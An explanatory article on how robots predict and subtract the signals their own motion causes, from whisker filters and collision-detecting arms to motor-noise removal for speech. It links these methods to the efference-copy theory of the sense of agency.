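# How robots cancel their own noise and motion, and whether this amounts to a sense of agency

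## The signals a moving robot causes in its own sensors

A moving robot causes part of what its own sensors register. When a humanoid turns its head towards someone who is talking, the microphones in its head pick up the neck motor, and the camera image slides sideways although nothing in the room has moved. Engineers handle both effects in broadly the same way, using software that predicts or estimates the robot's own contribution and removes it, so that what remains comes more or less from the room. Biologists described this operation in animals in 1950. Psychologists and philosophers later proposed it as the basis of the human sense of agency, the sense of causing an action and, through it, events in the world. This history raises the question of whether a robot that cancels its own noise and motion already meets some of the conditions for a minimal sense of agency.

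In *Active Audition for Humanoid* (2000), Nakadai and colleagues had the humanoid SIG turn its head to set its microphones at right angles to a sound source and to bring possible sources into the camera's view. Turning helped SIG track the source, but it also made motor noise, which the system had to cancel with the help of the motor control signals. Keeping still would have avoided that noise but lost the benefit of turning. Noise can also come from more than one part of a robot. For *Augmenting Bottleneck Features of Deep Neural Network Employing Motor State* (2018), researchers recorded both fan noise and movement noise from the robot JIBO through a single microphone at the front of its head. The experiment in *Direction of Arrival Estimation Using Microphone Array Processing for Moving Humanoid Robots* (2024) turned the head of a NAO humanoid, which carried four microphones, at 180 degrees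 per second. At that speed, a camera on the head taking 30 pictures a second would turn 6 degrees between pictures.

Sommer and Wurtz (2008), in *Brain Circuits for the Internal Monitoring of Movements*, illustrate the visual half of the problem with a security guard who steers a camera by joystick. Each time the guard recentres the camera, the picture jumps across the monitor and the guard is briefly disoriented. People move their eyes about twice a second without noticing such a jump. Sommer and Wurtz attribute this to a warning signal that the brain's visual system receives about each eye movement.

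### One reading, two causes

Write the sensor reading at a given moment as a sum:

s = a + w

Here a is the part of the signal that the robot's own action causes, and w is the part that the outside world causes. Biologists call them reafference and exafference. Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer (2021), in *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution*, point out that the two words classify episodes of sensing by their cause, not sensors by their type, so the same microphone can pick up both. For sound, the two parts do add, because the pressure from a motor and the pressure from a voice sum at the microphone. Brightness in an image does not add, since a person walking past a wall hides part of the wall. The motion of things across the image does add, to a good approximation, while the camera only rotates.

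Suppose a robot's head camera takes 30 pictures a second, each 640 pixels wide and covering 64 degrees, or 10 pixels per degree. If the head turns right at 30 degrees per second, it turns one degree per picture, so anything standing still should slide 10 pixels to the left from one picture to the next. With leftward motion counted as negative, the prediction p is −10. If a patch of wall slides by −10, subtracting the prediction leaves −10 − (−10) = 0, and the software can treat the wall as still. If a patch on a walking person's coat slides by −13, the subtraction leaves a residual r of −3, which corresponds to the person crossing to the left at 9 degrees per second.

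The example worked because the prediction was exact. In general,

r = s − p = w + (a − p)

so any error in the prediction ends up in the residual, mixed with the signal from the world. Suppose the neck is worn and turns only nine tenths as far as the software predicts. The wall now slides by −9, the residual is +1, and a wall that has not moved seems to drift to the right at 3 degrees per second. The walker's residual shrinks to −2. Nothing in a single residual tells the two terms apart.

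People make the same mistake. Hoffmann (2018) describes patients with polyneuritis, a nerve disease that weakens feedback from the muscles. When they press a hand against a wall, they report that the wall seems to give way a little. Their muscles return less feedback than the effort should produce, as they would if the wall were yielding.

### Where the idea comes from

In *Das Reafferenzprinzip*, Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt (1950) asked why an animal's reflexes do not counteract its own movements. Many animals turn along with a scene that moves around them, which keeps their view steady (the optokinetic response). When the animal itself turns, the scene sweeps across its eyes in much the same way, but the reflex does not turn it back.

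An experiment on flies counted against the idea that the nervous system simply switches the reflex off during voluntary movement. *A History of Corollary Discharge* (Fukutomi and Carlson, 2020) describes how researchers rotated a fly's head by 180 degrees about the long axis of its body, which reversed the horizontal motion the fly saw. Once the fly began to turn in either direction, it kept circling. *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness* (Vallortigara, 2021) adds that the fly moved fairly normally in darkness. The circling therefore depended on vision, which means the reflex was still active while the fly moved.

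Subtracting the expected signal from the actual one explains how both flies behave. With the robot's numbers, a normal fly turning right expects −10 and gets −10, so there is nothing left to respond to. The fly with the rotated head expects −10 but gets +10, which leaves +20. The scene seems to rush to the right, so the reflex turns the fly further right, which produces more error. Both observations are needed to support this explanation, because the circling alone would also fit a reflex that is always on and never corrected. Such a reflex would stop a normal fly from turning at all.

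Roger Sperry, working independently in the United States, reached a similar conclusion the same year. According to Fukutomi and Carlson, Sperry rotated one eye of a swellfish, covered the other with foil, and saw the fish swim in circles. The circling stopped when he removed the part of the optic tectum (a visual area of the midbrain) that received input from the rotated eye, but not when he removed the balance organs or other brain regions.

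Sperry named the internal signal "corollary discharge", while von Holst and Mittelstaedt called it an "efference copy". Many authors use the terms interchangeably. Fukutomi and Carlson prefer to use "corollary discharge" for any motor-related signal that influences sensing, including one that only blocks a sense briefly, and "efference copy" for a signal used to subtract self-generated input. For robots, the useful definition of an efference copy is a copy of the motor command that goes to the perceptual system.

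### The comparator, step by step

A command to a neck motor and a camera image are in different units, so one can't be subtracted directly from the other. A forward model translates between them by using the motor command and the robot's current state to predict the sensory result.

1. The controller sends a motor command, such as "turn right at 30 degrees per second", to the neck.
2. An efference copy of the command goes to the software that processes the camera or microphone signal.
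3. The forward model combines the copy with the current state, for instance the head's angle and speed, and predicts the self-generated signal.
4. The software holds the prediction until the matching sensor reading arrives. Motors take time to start and cameras take time to deliver, and a prediction that is one picture early would add a false 10 pixels at the start of every turn.
5. The comparator subtracts the prediction from the reading. The result is the residual.
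6. Some other part of the system uses the residual. It may raise an alarm when the residual passes a threshold, or hand it on to a speech recogniser. Many systems also use it to correct the forward model, as the adaptive filters in whiskered robots do.

Researchers have disagreed about where the residual should go. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt sent it up to higher centres as information about the outside world. The control theorist William Powers objected that they had come close to inventing control theory but misrouted one signal. In *The Reafference Principle and Control Theory* (2010), he treats the difference between command and feedback as an error signal that belongs on the outgoing path to the muscles, where it corrects the movement. His objection is persuasive for posture. A robot can use both routes, because one subtraction can feed a controller and another can feed perception.

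Self-generated signals can also be useful. African mormyrid fish emit electric pulses, and Fukutomi and Carlson note that a fish uses its own pulses to probe its surroundings, although the same pulses are noise when it attends to other fish. Jékely and colleagues argue more generally that the sensory effects of one's own actions are a resource because they are predictable.

### What the prediction can rest on

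So far, the robot has predicted its own effect on its sensors from the motor command. It can also estimate that effect from a motion measurement or from a learned pattern of the signals it causes.

The motor command is available before the robot moves, which leaves time to predict the sensor signals the movement will cause. But the command describes only the commanded movement, and the actual movement can differ if a wheel slips or the neck jams.

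A motion measurement records movement after it happens, using an encoder in the joint or wheel or an inertial sensor such as a gyroscope. It registers slips and jams, but it arrives later than a copy of the motor command and doesn't show what caused the movement. Animals have both kinds of signal. Sommer and Wurtz observe that the copy of an eye-movement command reaches the monkey's cortex before the eye moves, while position signals from the eye muscles arrive afterwards.

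Software trained on enough of a robot's own noise can pick that noise out of a recording, but the noise changes. *Open-Set Ego-Noise Separation for Legged-Robot Audition* (2026) contrasts the steady hum of drone rotors with the footsteps of legged robots, which are brief, spread over many frequencies, and depend on the mass, stiffness and damping of the floor. It concludes that a fixed, generic noise model is not enough for high-quality suppression.

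### The pushed-robot test

A simple test distinguishes systems that rely on the motor command from systems that rely on a measurement. The robot drives itself along a path, then someone pushes it along the same path at the same speed with its motors off, and the tester checks whether the software treats the two runs differently. The motors have to be off, or at least slack, because a controller trying to hold its position will issue commands when someone pushes the robot.

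The table applies this to the turning head as it looks at a still wall. The last row adds the reverse case, in which the command goes out but the neck does not move.

| What happens to the head | Slide of the wall | Residual if the prediction uses the command | Residual if the prediction uses a gyroscope |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neck motor turns it | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| A hand turns it in the same way | −10 | −10 | 0 |
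| The motor gets the command, but the neck is jammed | 0 | +10 | 0 |

The gyroscope keeps the picture steady in every row, which is enough if that is the only goal. But its result is also the same in every row, so a system that relies on it cannot tell whether the robot turned itself or something else turned it. The command-based system is wrong about the wall in two of the three rows, but these errors are evidence that the movement did not match the command.

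Versions of this test on animals have long been physiologists' standard way to find out whether a copy of the command is involved. Fukutomi and Carlson describe nerve fibres that damp the flow sensors along a dogfish's body. The fibres were active when the fish swam and silent when the observer moved it, which suggests that the command activates them. In crayfish, certain visual neurons stopped responding to moving objects whether the animal moved its eye or the experimenter did, and in the second case the cause can only have been sensory feedback. Sommer and Wurtz report a finer version in monkeys, in which experimenters used small currents to displace the eye while the monkey prepared to look at a target. When the current went to the neurons that drive the eye muscles, the monkey did not compensate, although position sense from the muscles was available. When it went to the superior colliculus,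 a midbrain area upstream of those neurons, the monkey compensated fully, presumably because the current there also evoked a copy of the command.

For systems that use learned patterns, the result of pushing the robot depends on the signal. A pushed robot with unpowered motors makes little motor noise, so a noise remover has less to remove. This changes the sound, but not the kind of information the software uses. Many robots also combine commands with measurements, and for them the result may be a matter of degree. The push test applies to every system described below. It matters most for the question of agency, because philosophers also often use being pushed as an example.

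### Sense of agency and sense of ownership

*Philosophical conceptions of the self* (2000), by the philosopher Shaun Gallagher, defines the sense of agency as "the sense that I am the one who is causing or generating an action". The sense of ownership is the sense that I am the one undergoing an experience, for instance that the moving body is mine, whether or not I meant to move it. When I reach for a cup, I have both senses and cannot tell them apart. When somebody pushes me from behind, or a doctor lifts my arm during an examination, I have only the sense of ownership, because the body that moves is mine but I did not move it.

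De Haan and de Bruin, in *Reconstructing the minimal self*, argue from Gallagher's own examples that the senses of agency and ownership influence each other, and they propose a more gradual distinction that allows for blends. Even on their reading, being pushed and walking are different experiences, and a theory of agency has to explain the difference.

The comparator became an explanation of the sense of agency through psychiatry. Some patients with schizophrenia report that another person is moving their body, or that they hear a voice from outside, which is their own inner speech. Vallortigara credits Irwin Feinberg with first suggesting that a failing efference copy mechanism might cause some symptoms of psychosis, an idea that the psychologist Christopher Frith then developed. If the brain does not predict the results of a person's own action, those results seem to come from outside.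 By the same reasoning, when the prediction succeeds, as it does in healthy people, the action feels like one's own.

Gallagher's version of the theory has two comparisons. The first compares the predicted result of a command with the intention, before any feedback arrives, and a match produces the sense of agency. The second compares the intention with feedback from the movement itself, and a match produces the sense of ownership. He cites evidence that patients with delusions of control have trouble with the first comparison but can still correct their movements from feedback, so they apparently do not lack control. Other versions of the theory, which human experiments have since tested, base the sense of agency on a match between the predicted and actual sensory signals. The numbered steps above use the same comparison, but an engineer keeps the residual and discards whatever matched,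 whereas the theory uses the match to explain the sense of agency.

When a person's sensations match their prediction, they first of all have a feeling, and inspecting a robot's code will not settle whether the robot feels anything. But philosophers and cognitive scientists have also proposed functional criteria for a sense of agency, which concern what a system computes and does and leave the question of feeling open. Judging a robot by these criteria requires knowing what its software compares with what, and whether its prediction is based on a command, a measurement or a learned pattern.

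## Touch: subtracting a whisker's own movement and detecting collisions

The robot SCRATCHbot is the clearest case of a motor command cancelling a sensation. Motors sweep the 18 plastic whiskers on its head back and forth so that it can find objects by touch where cameras fail, such as underground or in smoke. Each whisker has a small magnet at its base, held in a flexible polymer socket, and a sensor that measures how far the magnet shifts. The magnet shifts when the whisker hits something, but it also shifts when the whisker swings through empty air, because the whisker has inertia. A detection threshold high enough to filter out the swinging will also miss light touches.

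*Adaptive Cancelation of Self-Generated Sensory Signals in a Whisking Robot* (Anderson, Pearson and colleagues, 2010) uses adaptive noise cancelling to subtract the signals caused by a whisker's own movement. In this technique, a filter learns to predict the noise from a related signal and subtracts its prediction. Electrical engineers already used it against many kinds of noise. The new step was to use a copy of the robot's own whisking command as the related signal.

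### Why minimising the output removes only the noise

The noise-cancelling literature has its own letters. The sensor reading is

x = s + v

where s is the touch (w in the sums for the turning head) and v is the swing (a in those sums). The software sees only x. It also has a reference input u, which for the whisker is the copy of the command. The filter turns u into a prediction y, and the subtraction leaves

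z = x − y = s + (v − y)

The software never observes v on its own, so it cannot check directly whether y is right. It can measure the power of z, meaning the average of z². With E[ ] for an average, and all signals averaging zero,

E[z²] = E[s²] + E[(v − y)²] + 2E[s(v − y)]

The last term averages the touch multiplied by the prediction error. Both v and y come from the command. If the touches are uncorrelated with the command, positive and negative products cancel out over time and the term vanishes:

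E[z²] = E[s²] + E[(v − y)²]

The filter's settings cannot change E[s²], so any adjustment that lowers the power of z must bring y closer to v. If the touches have a power of 4 and the swing has a power of 9, the output starts at 13 and cannot fall below 4, the point at which only the touches remain. The filter can therefore use its own output as its error signal, without anyone labelling which readings contained a touch.

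All this depends on u being uncorrelated with s. If they are correlated, the last term stays, and the filter can lower the output further by removing some of the touch signal as well.

### The least-mean-squares rule, with numbers

The simplest filter multiplies the current command by one weight b, so that y = b × u. The least-mean-squares rule adjusts the weight after every reading:

new b = b + μ × u × z

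Here μ is the learning rate, a small constant. The weight goes up when the output has the same sign as the command, because the prediction was too weak, and goes down when the signs differ.

Suppose swinging always produces v = 2u, so the correct weight is 2. The weight starts at 0, μ is 0.25, and nothing touches the whisker.

1. The command is 1 and the reading is 2. The prediction is 0, so z = 2, and the weight becomes 0 + 0.25 × 1 × 2 = 0.5.
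2. The command is −1 and the reading is −2. The prediction is −0.5, so z = −1.5, and the weight becomes 0.5 + 0.25 × (−1) × (−1.5) = 0.875.

Each step removes a quarter of the remaining error, so the weight approaches 2. Suppose that once it reaches 2, something touches the whisker and adds 4 to the reading while the command is 1. The reading is 6 and the prediction is 2, so the output is 4, which is the touch. But the rule treats that 4 as an error and raises the weight to 3. At the next command of 1, with nothing touching the whisker, the reading is 2 and the prediction is 3, so the robot falsely registers a touch of −1.

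With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight would have moved only to 2.04 and the false touch would have been −0.04, but learning from scratch would take nearly thirty times as many steps. Over a long run, the disturbances to the weight also cancel out, provided touches come as often with a negative command as with a positive one, which is the uncorrelatedness assumption again.

A real whisker keeps swinging after the command has changed, so the filter needs past commands too. SCRATCHbot's whisker took about 200 milliseconds to settle and its sensor delivered 200 readings a second, so a standard filter needed 40 weights, one for each of the last 40 commands. Anderson and colleagues replaced the 40 delayed commands with five Laguerre functions, a family of decaying response shapes whose weighted sum can imitate the whisker's response. This cut the multiplications and divisions per reading from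 121 to 31. The new filter could process all 18 whiskers in the time the standard one would need for four.

### What the filter did for SCRATCHbot

The experiment used one 20-centimetre whisker on a robot whose head stayed still. The commands came from recordings of a real rat, slowed to about three sweeps a second to suit the larger machine. Each of the two runs lasted two minutes.

In one run the whisker swung freely, and by the last 20 seconds the filter's prediction accounted for 94% of the variance in the sensor signal. In the other run an experimenter held a thin plastic rod in the whisker's path at random times, and the software reported a contact whenever the signal crossed a threshold. When the threshold was set to catch 95% of the contacts, there were about 0.53 false positives per forward sweep with the raw signal and about 0.04 with the cleaned signal. At three sweeps a second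 for two minutes, that is roughly 190 false alarms versus 14.

The test conditions favoured the filter. The team ran the signals through a low-pass filter at 5 hertz, which removed overtones that a linear filter cannot predict. The video gave contact times only to the nearest second, so the researchers found the exact times by inspecting the cleaned signal, which was also the signal they were testing. That could have biased the results somewhat towards the cleaned signal, though probably not by a factor of thirteen. The commands ran in a loop while the rod arrived at random, so the assumption that the two were uncorrelated was true by design.

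### Touches that go along with the command

A robot exploring a room would often break that assumption. Suppose its whisker hits a wall at the same point of every sweep, adding 0.5u to the reading. The output power is now lowest at a weight of 2.5, where the output is zero and the robot no longer detects the wall. When the robot moves away, the filter still predicts 2.5u but the reading is 2u, and the remainder of −0.5u looks like a contact in empty space. This happens because the rule cancels any signal that reliably varies with the command, whether it comes from a fixed wall or the whisker's own inertia.

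This is a general problem with the technique. James (1997), who used it on biomedical signals, warns that the reference input may contain components correlated with the signal one wants to keep.

It also matters where the software takes its copy. SCRATCHbot's u is the desired whisker angle, which a feedback controller converts into the motor command. When the rod blocks the whisker, the controller responds to the error in angle, so the motor command already depends on the touch. A filter that used this command as its reference could cancel part of the touch signal. The desired angle stays the same when the whisker hits something, unless the robot changes its sweep in response.

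Chance contacts also disrupt the adaptation, as the worked example suggests. When Anderson and colleagues varied the learning rate, contacts stood out most clearly at about 0.004 (on a scale that adjusts for the size of the command). At faster rates, this disruption made the contacts harder to see.

One remedy is to stop learning during a touch. Wilson, Assaf and colleagues (2021) did this in *A Multizone Cerebellar Chip for Bioinspired Adaptive Robot Control and Sensorimotor Processing*, using Bellabot, an industrial arm with 20 whiskers driven by artificial muscles. Whenever a whisker's deflection signal rose above a threshold, the software froze the filter's weights. This keeps contacts from altering the filter, but a self-generated signal that crossed the threshold would also block the learning that could remove it.

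The noise reduction was smaller on Bellabot than on SCRATCHbot. Averaged over the whiskers, the noise variance was 32% lower in the last minute of a 40-minute trial than in the first. The reduction reached 80% for some whiskers and was negligible for others. Wilson and colleagues found large reductions only where the command correlated strongly with the deflection signal. The artificial muscles behave nonlinearly and drift over time, so much of the noise had no simple relation to the command.

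### When the whisker is not linear

The filters described so far are linear, so they can scale and delay the frequencies in the command but cannot create new ones. If the command is a pure 3-hertz wave and the whisker also vibrates at 6, 9 and 12 hertz, the prediction will miss the vibrations above 3 hertz.

Anderson, Porrill and colleagues (2012), in *An Internal Model Architecture for Novelty Detection*, tried to get around this problem. Rhythmic whisking produces a rhythmic signal, which can be predicted from its own recent values, so they also gave the filter recent readings from the whisker. They compared three versions, using the command copy alone, the whisker readings alone, or both. They tested these on 100 seconds of recordings from SCRATCHbot, during which an experimenter tapped the whisker at random. All three made the contacts far easier to see than in the raw signal.

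Differences between the filters appeared in a simulation of the robot's whisker, in which the researchers could set the nonlinearity and choose between regular and random whisking. They ran every combination 20 times. With random whisking and a linear whisker, the filter on the command copy did clearly better than the one on the whisker readings, because a random movement cannot be predicted from its own past. With regular whisking and a strongly nonlinear whisker, the filter on the command copy did barely better than no filter, while the one on the whisker readings kept most of its advantage. The filter with both inputs did well throughout.

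The lesson for engineers is to use both, but a filter that works from the whisker's own past will learn to cancel anything regular, whoever causes it. In the recordings from the robot, it needed about 20 seconds to learn the whisking rhythm, and it could learn the rhythm of a person tapping the whisker three times a second in the same way. In arguing for the use of whisker readings, the researchers assume that outside events are rare compared with the robot's movements and have different statistics. In their simulation, a contact came about once every five seconds.

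### Vibration in a robot's hand

The PR2, a two-armed robot from Willow Garage, has an accelerometer in each gripper that can detect the brief vibration when a finger touches an object. The motors and gears in the wrist and gripper shake the same accelerometer at similar frequencies, so a frequency filter cannot separate this vibration from the vibration of contact.

Kuchenbecker and McMahan (2012), in *Spectral Subtraction of Robot Motion Noise for Improved Event Detection*, borrowed a method from speech processing. They first ran the wrist and gripper together at every combination of speeds, from full speed one way to full speed the other in steps of 10%, which makes 441 combinations. For each they stored the average strength of the vibration in every frequency band, along with its standard deviation. In use, the software cuts the signal into blocks of 64 samples, looks up the stored noise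 for the current joint speeds, and subtracts it band by band:

cleaned strength = measured strength − (mean noise + one standard deviation)

The software sets negative results to zero. If the noise in a band averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1, a measured 9 becomes 3 and a measured 4 becomes 0. Subtracting the standard deviation as well as the average removes more noise, but it also erases faint touches in bands where the noise varies a lot.

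The method significantly improved the signal-to-noise ratio on the PR2. Each block delays the signal by about 21 milliseconds, which is too little for a human operator to notice. The table does not change as the robot works, so a lasting contact cannot corrupt it. But if a gear wears, the table will be wrong until somebody records it again.

Kuchenbecker and McMahan compare their approach to the way the human nervous system uses motor commands to predict sensation. But the speeds they look up are measured by optical encoders in the joints.

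### How an arm detects a collision

Robot arms that work beside people need to detect when they hit someone, but covering an arm in touch sensors is costly. The usual solution is to use the whole arm as the sensor. Software calculates how the arm should move given the torque of its motors, and attributes any difference from its actual movement to an outside force.

A robot could calculate the external torque on a joint directly from Newton's laws, since the torque that moves the joint equals the motor torque plus any external torque, less gravity and friction. But this requires the joint's acceleration, and joint sensors measure position. Calculating acceleration from position means differentiating twice, which amplifies the noise badly. In 2003, De Luca and Mattone proposed tracking momentum instead, which requires only velocity, as *A Modal-Space Formulation for Momentum Observer Contact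 Estimation* (2025) recounts.

Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer (2017), in *Robot Collisions*, set out the standard version. The arm's momentum is p = M(q)q̇, where q stands for the joint angles, q̇ for their velocities, and M for the arm's inertia in its current pose. Leaving friction aside, momentum changes at the rate

ṗ = τₘ + τₑₓₜ − β

where τₘ is the motor torque, τₑₓₜ is the external torque, and β collects gravity and the forces that moving joints exert on one another. The residual is

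r(t) = K [ p(t) − p(0) − ∫₀ᵗ (τₘ − β + r) ds ]

The bracket holds the momentum that the arm has gained, minus the momentum that the motors, the known forces and the external torque found so far can explain. K is a gain that the engineer chooses. If the model of the arm is exact, the formula simplifies to

ṙ = K(τₑₓₜ − r)

So r follows the external torque with a lag of about 1/K seconds and stays at zero during free motion, however fast the arm moves. It also responds when the arm is still, unlike a simpler method that monitors the arm's energy.

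The residual has one value per joint, which helps to locate the contact. A push on the fourth link can load joints 1 to 4 but not those beyond it, so the last joint whose residual crosses its threshold shows which link was touched. When a person blocked a moving arm by hand at its fourth link, the residuals of joints 2 and 4 crossed their thresholds, those of joints 5 to 7 did not, and the software identified the correct link.

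### Thresholds, delays and friction

In practice the residual is never exactly zero. Haddadin and colleagues recommend setting the detection threshold by recording the residual's largest value during motion without contact and adding a margin. In their experiment they used 5% of each joint's maximum torque, which is 9 newton-metres for the two strongest joints and 1.75 for the three weakest. This gave no false alarms anywhere in the arm's workspace.

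The gain K decides how quickly a push reaches the threshold. With K at 50 per second, a sudden external torque of 20 newton-metres takes the residual past the threshold of 9 after about 12 milliseconds, while a steady push of 8 newton-metres never reaches it. The survey's simulations suggest that near-immediate detection needs a gain of at least 500, but sensor noise, model errors and delays restricted the real arm to gains between 25 and 75.

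In one test, the researchers drove a robot arm into the head of a crash-test dummy at 2 metres per second. The residual began to rise and the alarm went off about 5 milliseconds after the contact force began to rise. Most of that delay came from the arm's flexible joints, which slowed the transmission of the force to the sensors. The whole contact lasted about 10 milliseconds, so at this speed detection can do little about the first impact and mainly limits what follows, such as continued pushing or clamping. In the slower test with the blocked arm, the arm came to rest in about 200 milliseconds. Earlier tests by Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2008), in *Collision Detection and Reaction*, included impacts on human arms and chests at up to 2.7 metres per second, and the reaction strategies kept contact forces far below dangerous levels.

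Friction is the main source of error. The formula above leaves it out, so any friction that the software does not correct for appears in the residual as if someone were pushing the arm. Friction is hard to model because it changes with speed, load, temperature and time. The arms in these experiments measure torque beyond the gearbox, so friction in the motor and gears does not enter the calculation. Cheaper arms estimate torque from the motor current, so this friction does affect their calculation.

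Unlike the whisker filter, the model of the arm does not learn, so it cannot absorb a lasting outside force. When Haddadin and colleagues attached a 2.4-kilogram weight to the arm without entering it in the controller, the residual correctly showed a steady downward force of about 23.5 newtons for the whole run of about a minute. The residual does not distinguish a load from a person leaning on the arm. Engineers can filter out its slow part to hide such offsets and detect sharp blows more reliably, but this also removes a person's steady push. The survey therefore proposes computing a slow estimate in parallel.

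### Recent work

Engineers are still extending the momentum residual to new kinds of robots. *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) applies it to legged robots and raises an alarm when the combined size of the residuals passes a threshold. *SafePR* (2025) applies it to parallel robots, in which several arms carry one platform, and the 2025 work on modal space adapts it to continuum robots, which bend along their length instead of at joints. Choosing the gain for these robots still means balancing fast detection against false alarms, so *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors* (2025) adds inertial sensors to ease that compromise.

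Others replace the physical model with a learned one. *Tactile Gesture Recognition with Built-in Joint Sensors for Industrial Robots* (2025) gives the usual reasons: physical models take a lot of work to build, need their thresholds tuned, and are sensitive to noise. But learning brings back the whisker filter's problem in a new form. A network that sees the latest joint readings can pick up the effects of a contact from them and predict the torque the contact causes, so the residual shrinks when it should grow.

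In *CoPRE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) deal with this by hiding the three most recent readings from the network while still giving it the commands for that period. The network trains only on motion without contact. They tested it on two arms without torque sensors, a low-cost ARX L5 and the right arm of a Unitree G1 humanoid, which pushed stacks of books that needed between 1.5 and 5.5 newtons to start sliding. The method detected 74.1% of the contacts on the ARX and 82.2% on the G1. When the network was also given the three most recent readings, with everything else the same, the figures were 3.7% and 64.4%.

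Conventional methods did much worse under the same rules. A physical model of the arm detected none of the contacts on the ARX and 42.2% on the G1, while an earlier kind of neural predictor detected none on the ARX and 16.3% on the G1. The zeros are partly due to strict calibration, which allowed no false alarms on recordings that included varied motion. When the researchers calibrated on the pushing motion alone, the neural predictor detected every contact with the heaviest stack on the ARX.

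The new method is also slow by the standards of the crash test. On the G1, its detection rate was 82.2% within the first half second of contact but only 20.7% within the first tenth. These were weak contacts at a few centimetres per second, so they are only loosely comparable to a blow to the head, but a person would want an arm to react sooner. Hiding three readings also protects the prediction only briefly. Zhu and colleagues note that during a sustained contact the affected readings enter the network's history, so the prediction can follow the contact and the residual can shrink.

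### Pushing the whisker, the hand and the arm

The pushed-robot test clearly distinguishes these systems. The results in the table follow from how each system computes its prediction, assuming that somebody moves the part along its usual path while its motors are off.

| System | What the prediction uses | What is left after the subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| SCRATCHbot, filter on the command copy | Desired whisker angle | The whole swing signal |
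| SCRATCHbot, filter on whisker readings alone | Recent sensor readings | Very little, once the pushing is regular |
| PR2 gripper | Joint speeds from encoders | The vibration, minus the stored noise for that speed |
| Arm with momentum residual | Motor torque and measured movement | The torque that the person applies |

The filter on the command copy treats a pushed whisker as a touched one, which is reasonable because a hand is moving it. The filter does not learn from the push, because the update multiplies the error by the command, which is zero. The reverse case, a command without the movement, occurs when the whisker hits a rod.

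Like the gyroscope on the turning head, the filter on whisker readings and the PR2's lookup table make the same prediction whether a motor or a person causes the movement. The version of the 2012 filter with both inputs falls somewhere in between, depending on how much weight it has learned to give each input.

The momentum residual relies heavily on measured movement, but it passes the test because it also depends on the motor torque. If the motors drive the arm, the torque and the movement agree and the residual stays near zero. If a person moves the arm, it gains momentum that the motors did not supply. If the arm jams against a table, the motors supply torque that does not turn into movement, and the residual reflects the force of the table on the arm.

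When the motors go slack and the arm drops under its own weight, the residual stays at zero because β includes gravity. The residual is also zero when the arm lowers itself under power. A zero residual therefore rules out an outside push but doesn't show whether the motors produced the movement. To determine that, the software would have to check the motor torque itself, which it already has but uses only as a term in the sum.

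## Hearing: predicting the robot's motor noise and its own voice

The sound source nearest a robot's microphone is often one of its own motors. In open air, sound pressure halves with each doubling of distance, so a neck motor 10 centimetres from the microphone is picked up 20 decibels louder than a talker a metre away, if the two are equally loud at the same distance. Nishimura, Nakano and colleagues (2006), in *Speech recognition for a robot under its motor noises*, put the resulting signal-to-noise ratio at less than 0 decibels, meaning the noise is stronger than the speech.

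A robot's motor noise changes with every movement. Ordinary spectral subtraction measures the background noise while nobody is speaking and subtracts its spectrum afterwards, which works for a fan but not for a moving arm. Microphone arrays, which separate sounds by direction, struggle too. Ince, Nakadai and colleagues explained in *A Robust Speech Recognition System against the Ego Noise of a Robot* (2010) that the motors' noise comes partly from one direction and partly from all around, because they sit very close to the microphones and behind body shells.

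Engineers could build quieter robots, but quiet motors and fans cost more than extra microphones, according to *Building for speech*. A legged robot can learn to put its feet down softly, but *Open-Set Ego-Noise Separation for Legged-Robot Audition* notes that it then walks more slowly and uses more energy. Software has to deal with the remaining noise.

### One stored noise for each gesture

Motor noise is predictable because a gesture makes almost the same noise every time. Ito, Kanayama and colleagues (2005), in *Internal noise suppression for speech recognition by small robots*, used this in two methods. One stored a noise spectrum for each motion and subtracted it whenever the robot made that motion. The other trained a neural network to predict the spectrum from the angular velocities of all the joints. Both worked better than ordinary spectral subtraction. The stored spectra worked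 well when the noise stayed steady during a motion, and the network also worked when the noise changed.

For each type of gesture, Nishimura and colleagues' system chose between recognisers prepared for that gesture's noise and a mask, which makes the recogniser ignore the parts of the sound that the gesture's recorded noise has made unreliable. Nishimura, Ishizuka and colleagues (2007), in *Noise Robust Automatic Speech Recognition Method for the Robot with Motor Noise*, then combined masks with subtraction. In tests on Honda's humanoid ASIMO with 34 kinds of noise, including gestures and walking, this combination outperformed a recogniser that had simply trained on many noise conditions.

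These gesture templates are the closest that motor-noise removal comes to an efference copy. Ince, Nakadai and colleagues report in *Automatic Speech Recognition Under Ego-motion Noise of a Robot* that Nishimura's system uses the motion command to select the template. The copy is coarse because it only identifies the gesture, and the software must also find the exact moment when the gesture starts. Ito's network probably used measured velocities rather than motion commands.

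The approach becomes impractical when a robot moves freely. The PR2's table of 441 noise recordings covered only two joints. Covering ten joints at just five speeds each would take almost ten million recordings, or 113 days at one second each. In *Robot ego‐noise suppression with labanotation‐template subtraction*, Jaroslavceva, Wake and colleagues reduce the number by describing movements in Labanotation, a dance notation that sorts movements into a finite set. Tested with five commercial speech recognisers, their method performed about as well as other methods.

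### Looking up the noise by joint state

Ince, Nakadai and colleagues (2009), in *Ego noise suppression of a robot using template subtraction*, instead predicted ASIMO's noise from the current state of its joints.

1. The robot moves about while nobody is speaking. Sensors measure the angle of every joint, and the software calculates velocity and acceleration from successive readings.
2. For each moment, the software stores these numbers together with the spectrum of the noise. Ten joints give 30 numbers. In the experiment, half an hour of recording at steps of 12.5 milliseconds provided up to 144,000 such pairs.
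3. When the robot is listening, the software looks for the stored joint state nearest to the current one, measured as the straight-line distance between the two sets of numbers.
4. It takes the noise spectrum stored with that state and subtracts it from the microphone signal.

The software repeats steps 3 and 4 at every time step, so it needs no information about which gesture is under way or when that gesture began. It relies on the assumption that the whole body's noise is the sum of its joints' noises.

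Ince and colleagues took inspiration from weakly electric fish, which learn what to subtract from their sensory input when they carry out a particular motor plan. But their robot uses joint sensors, so it predicts its motor noise from measured motion rather than from the motor plan.

### The subtraction, with numbers

Let X be the strength of the microphone signal in one frequency band at one moment, and D the strength of the stored noise in that band. The software multiplies X by a gain:

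gain = max(1 − α × D/X, β)

cleaned strength = gain × X

The over-subtraction factor α sets how much of the stored noise to remove. The spectral floor β is the smallest gain the software applies, so with a floor of 0.5 it never cuts a band by more than half.

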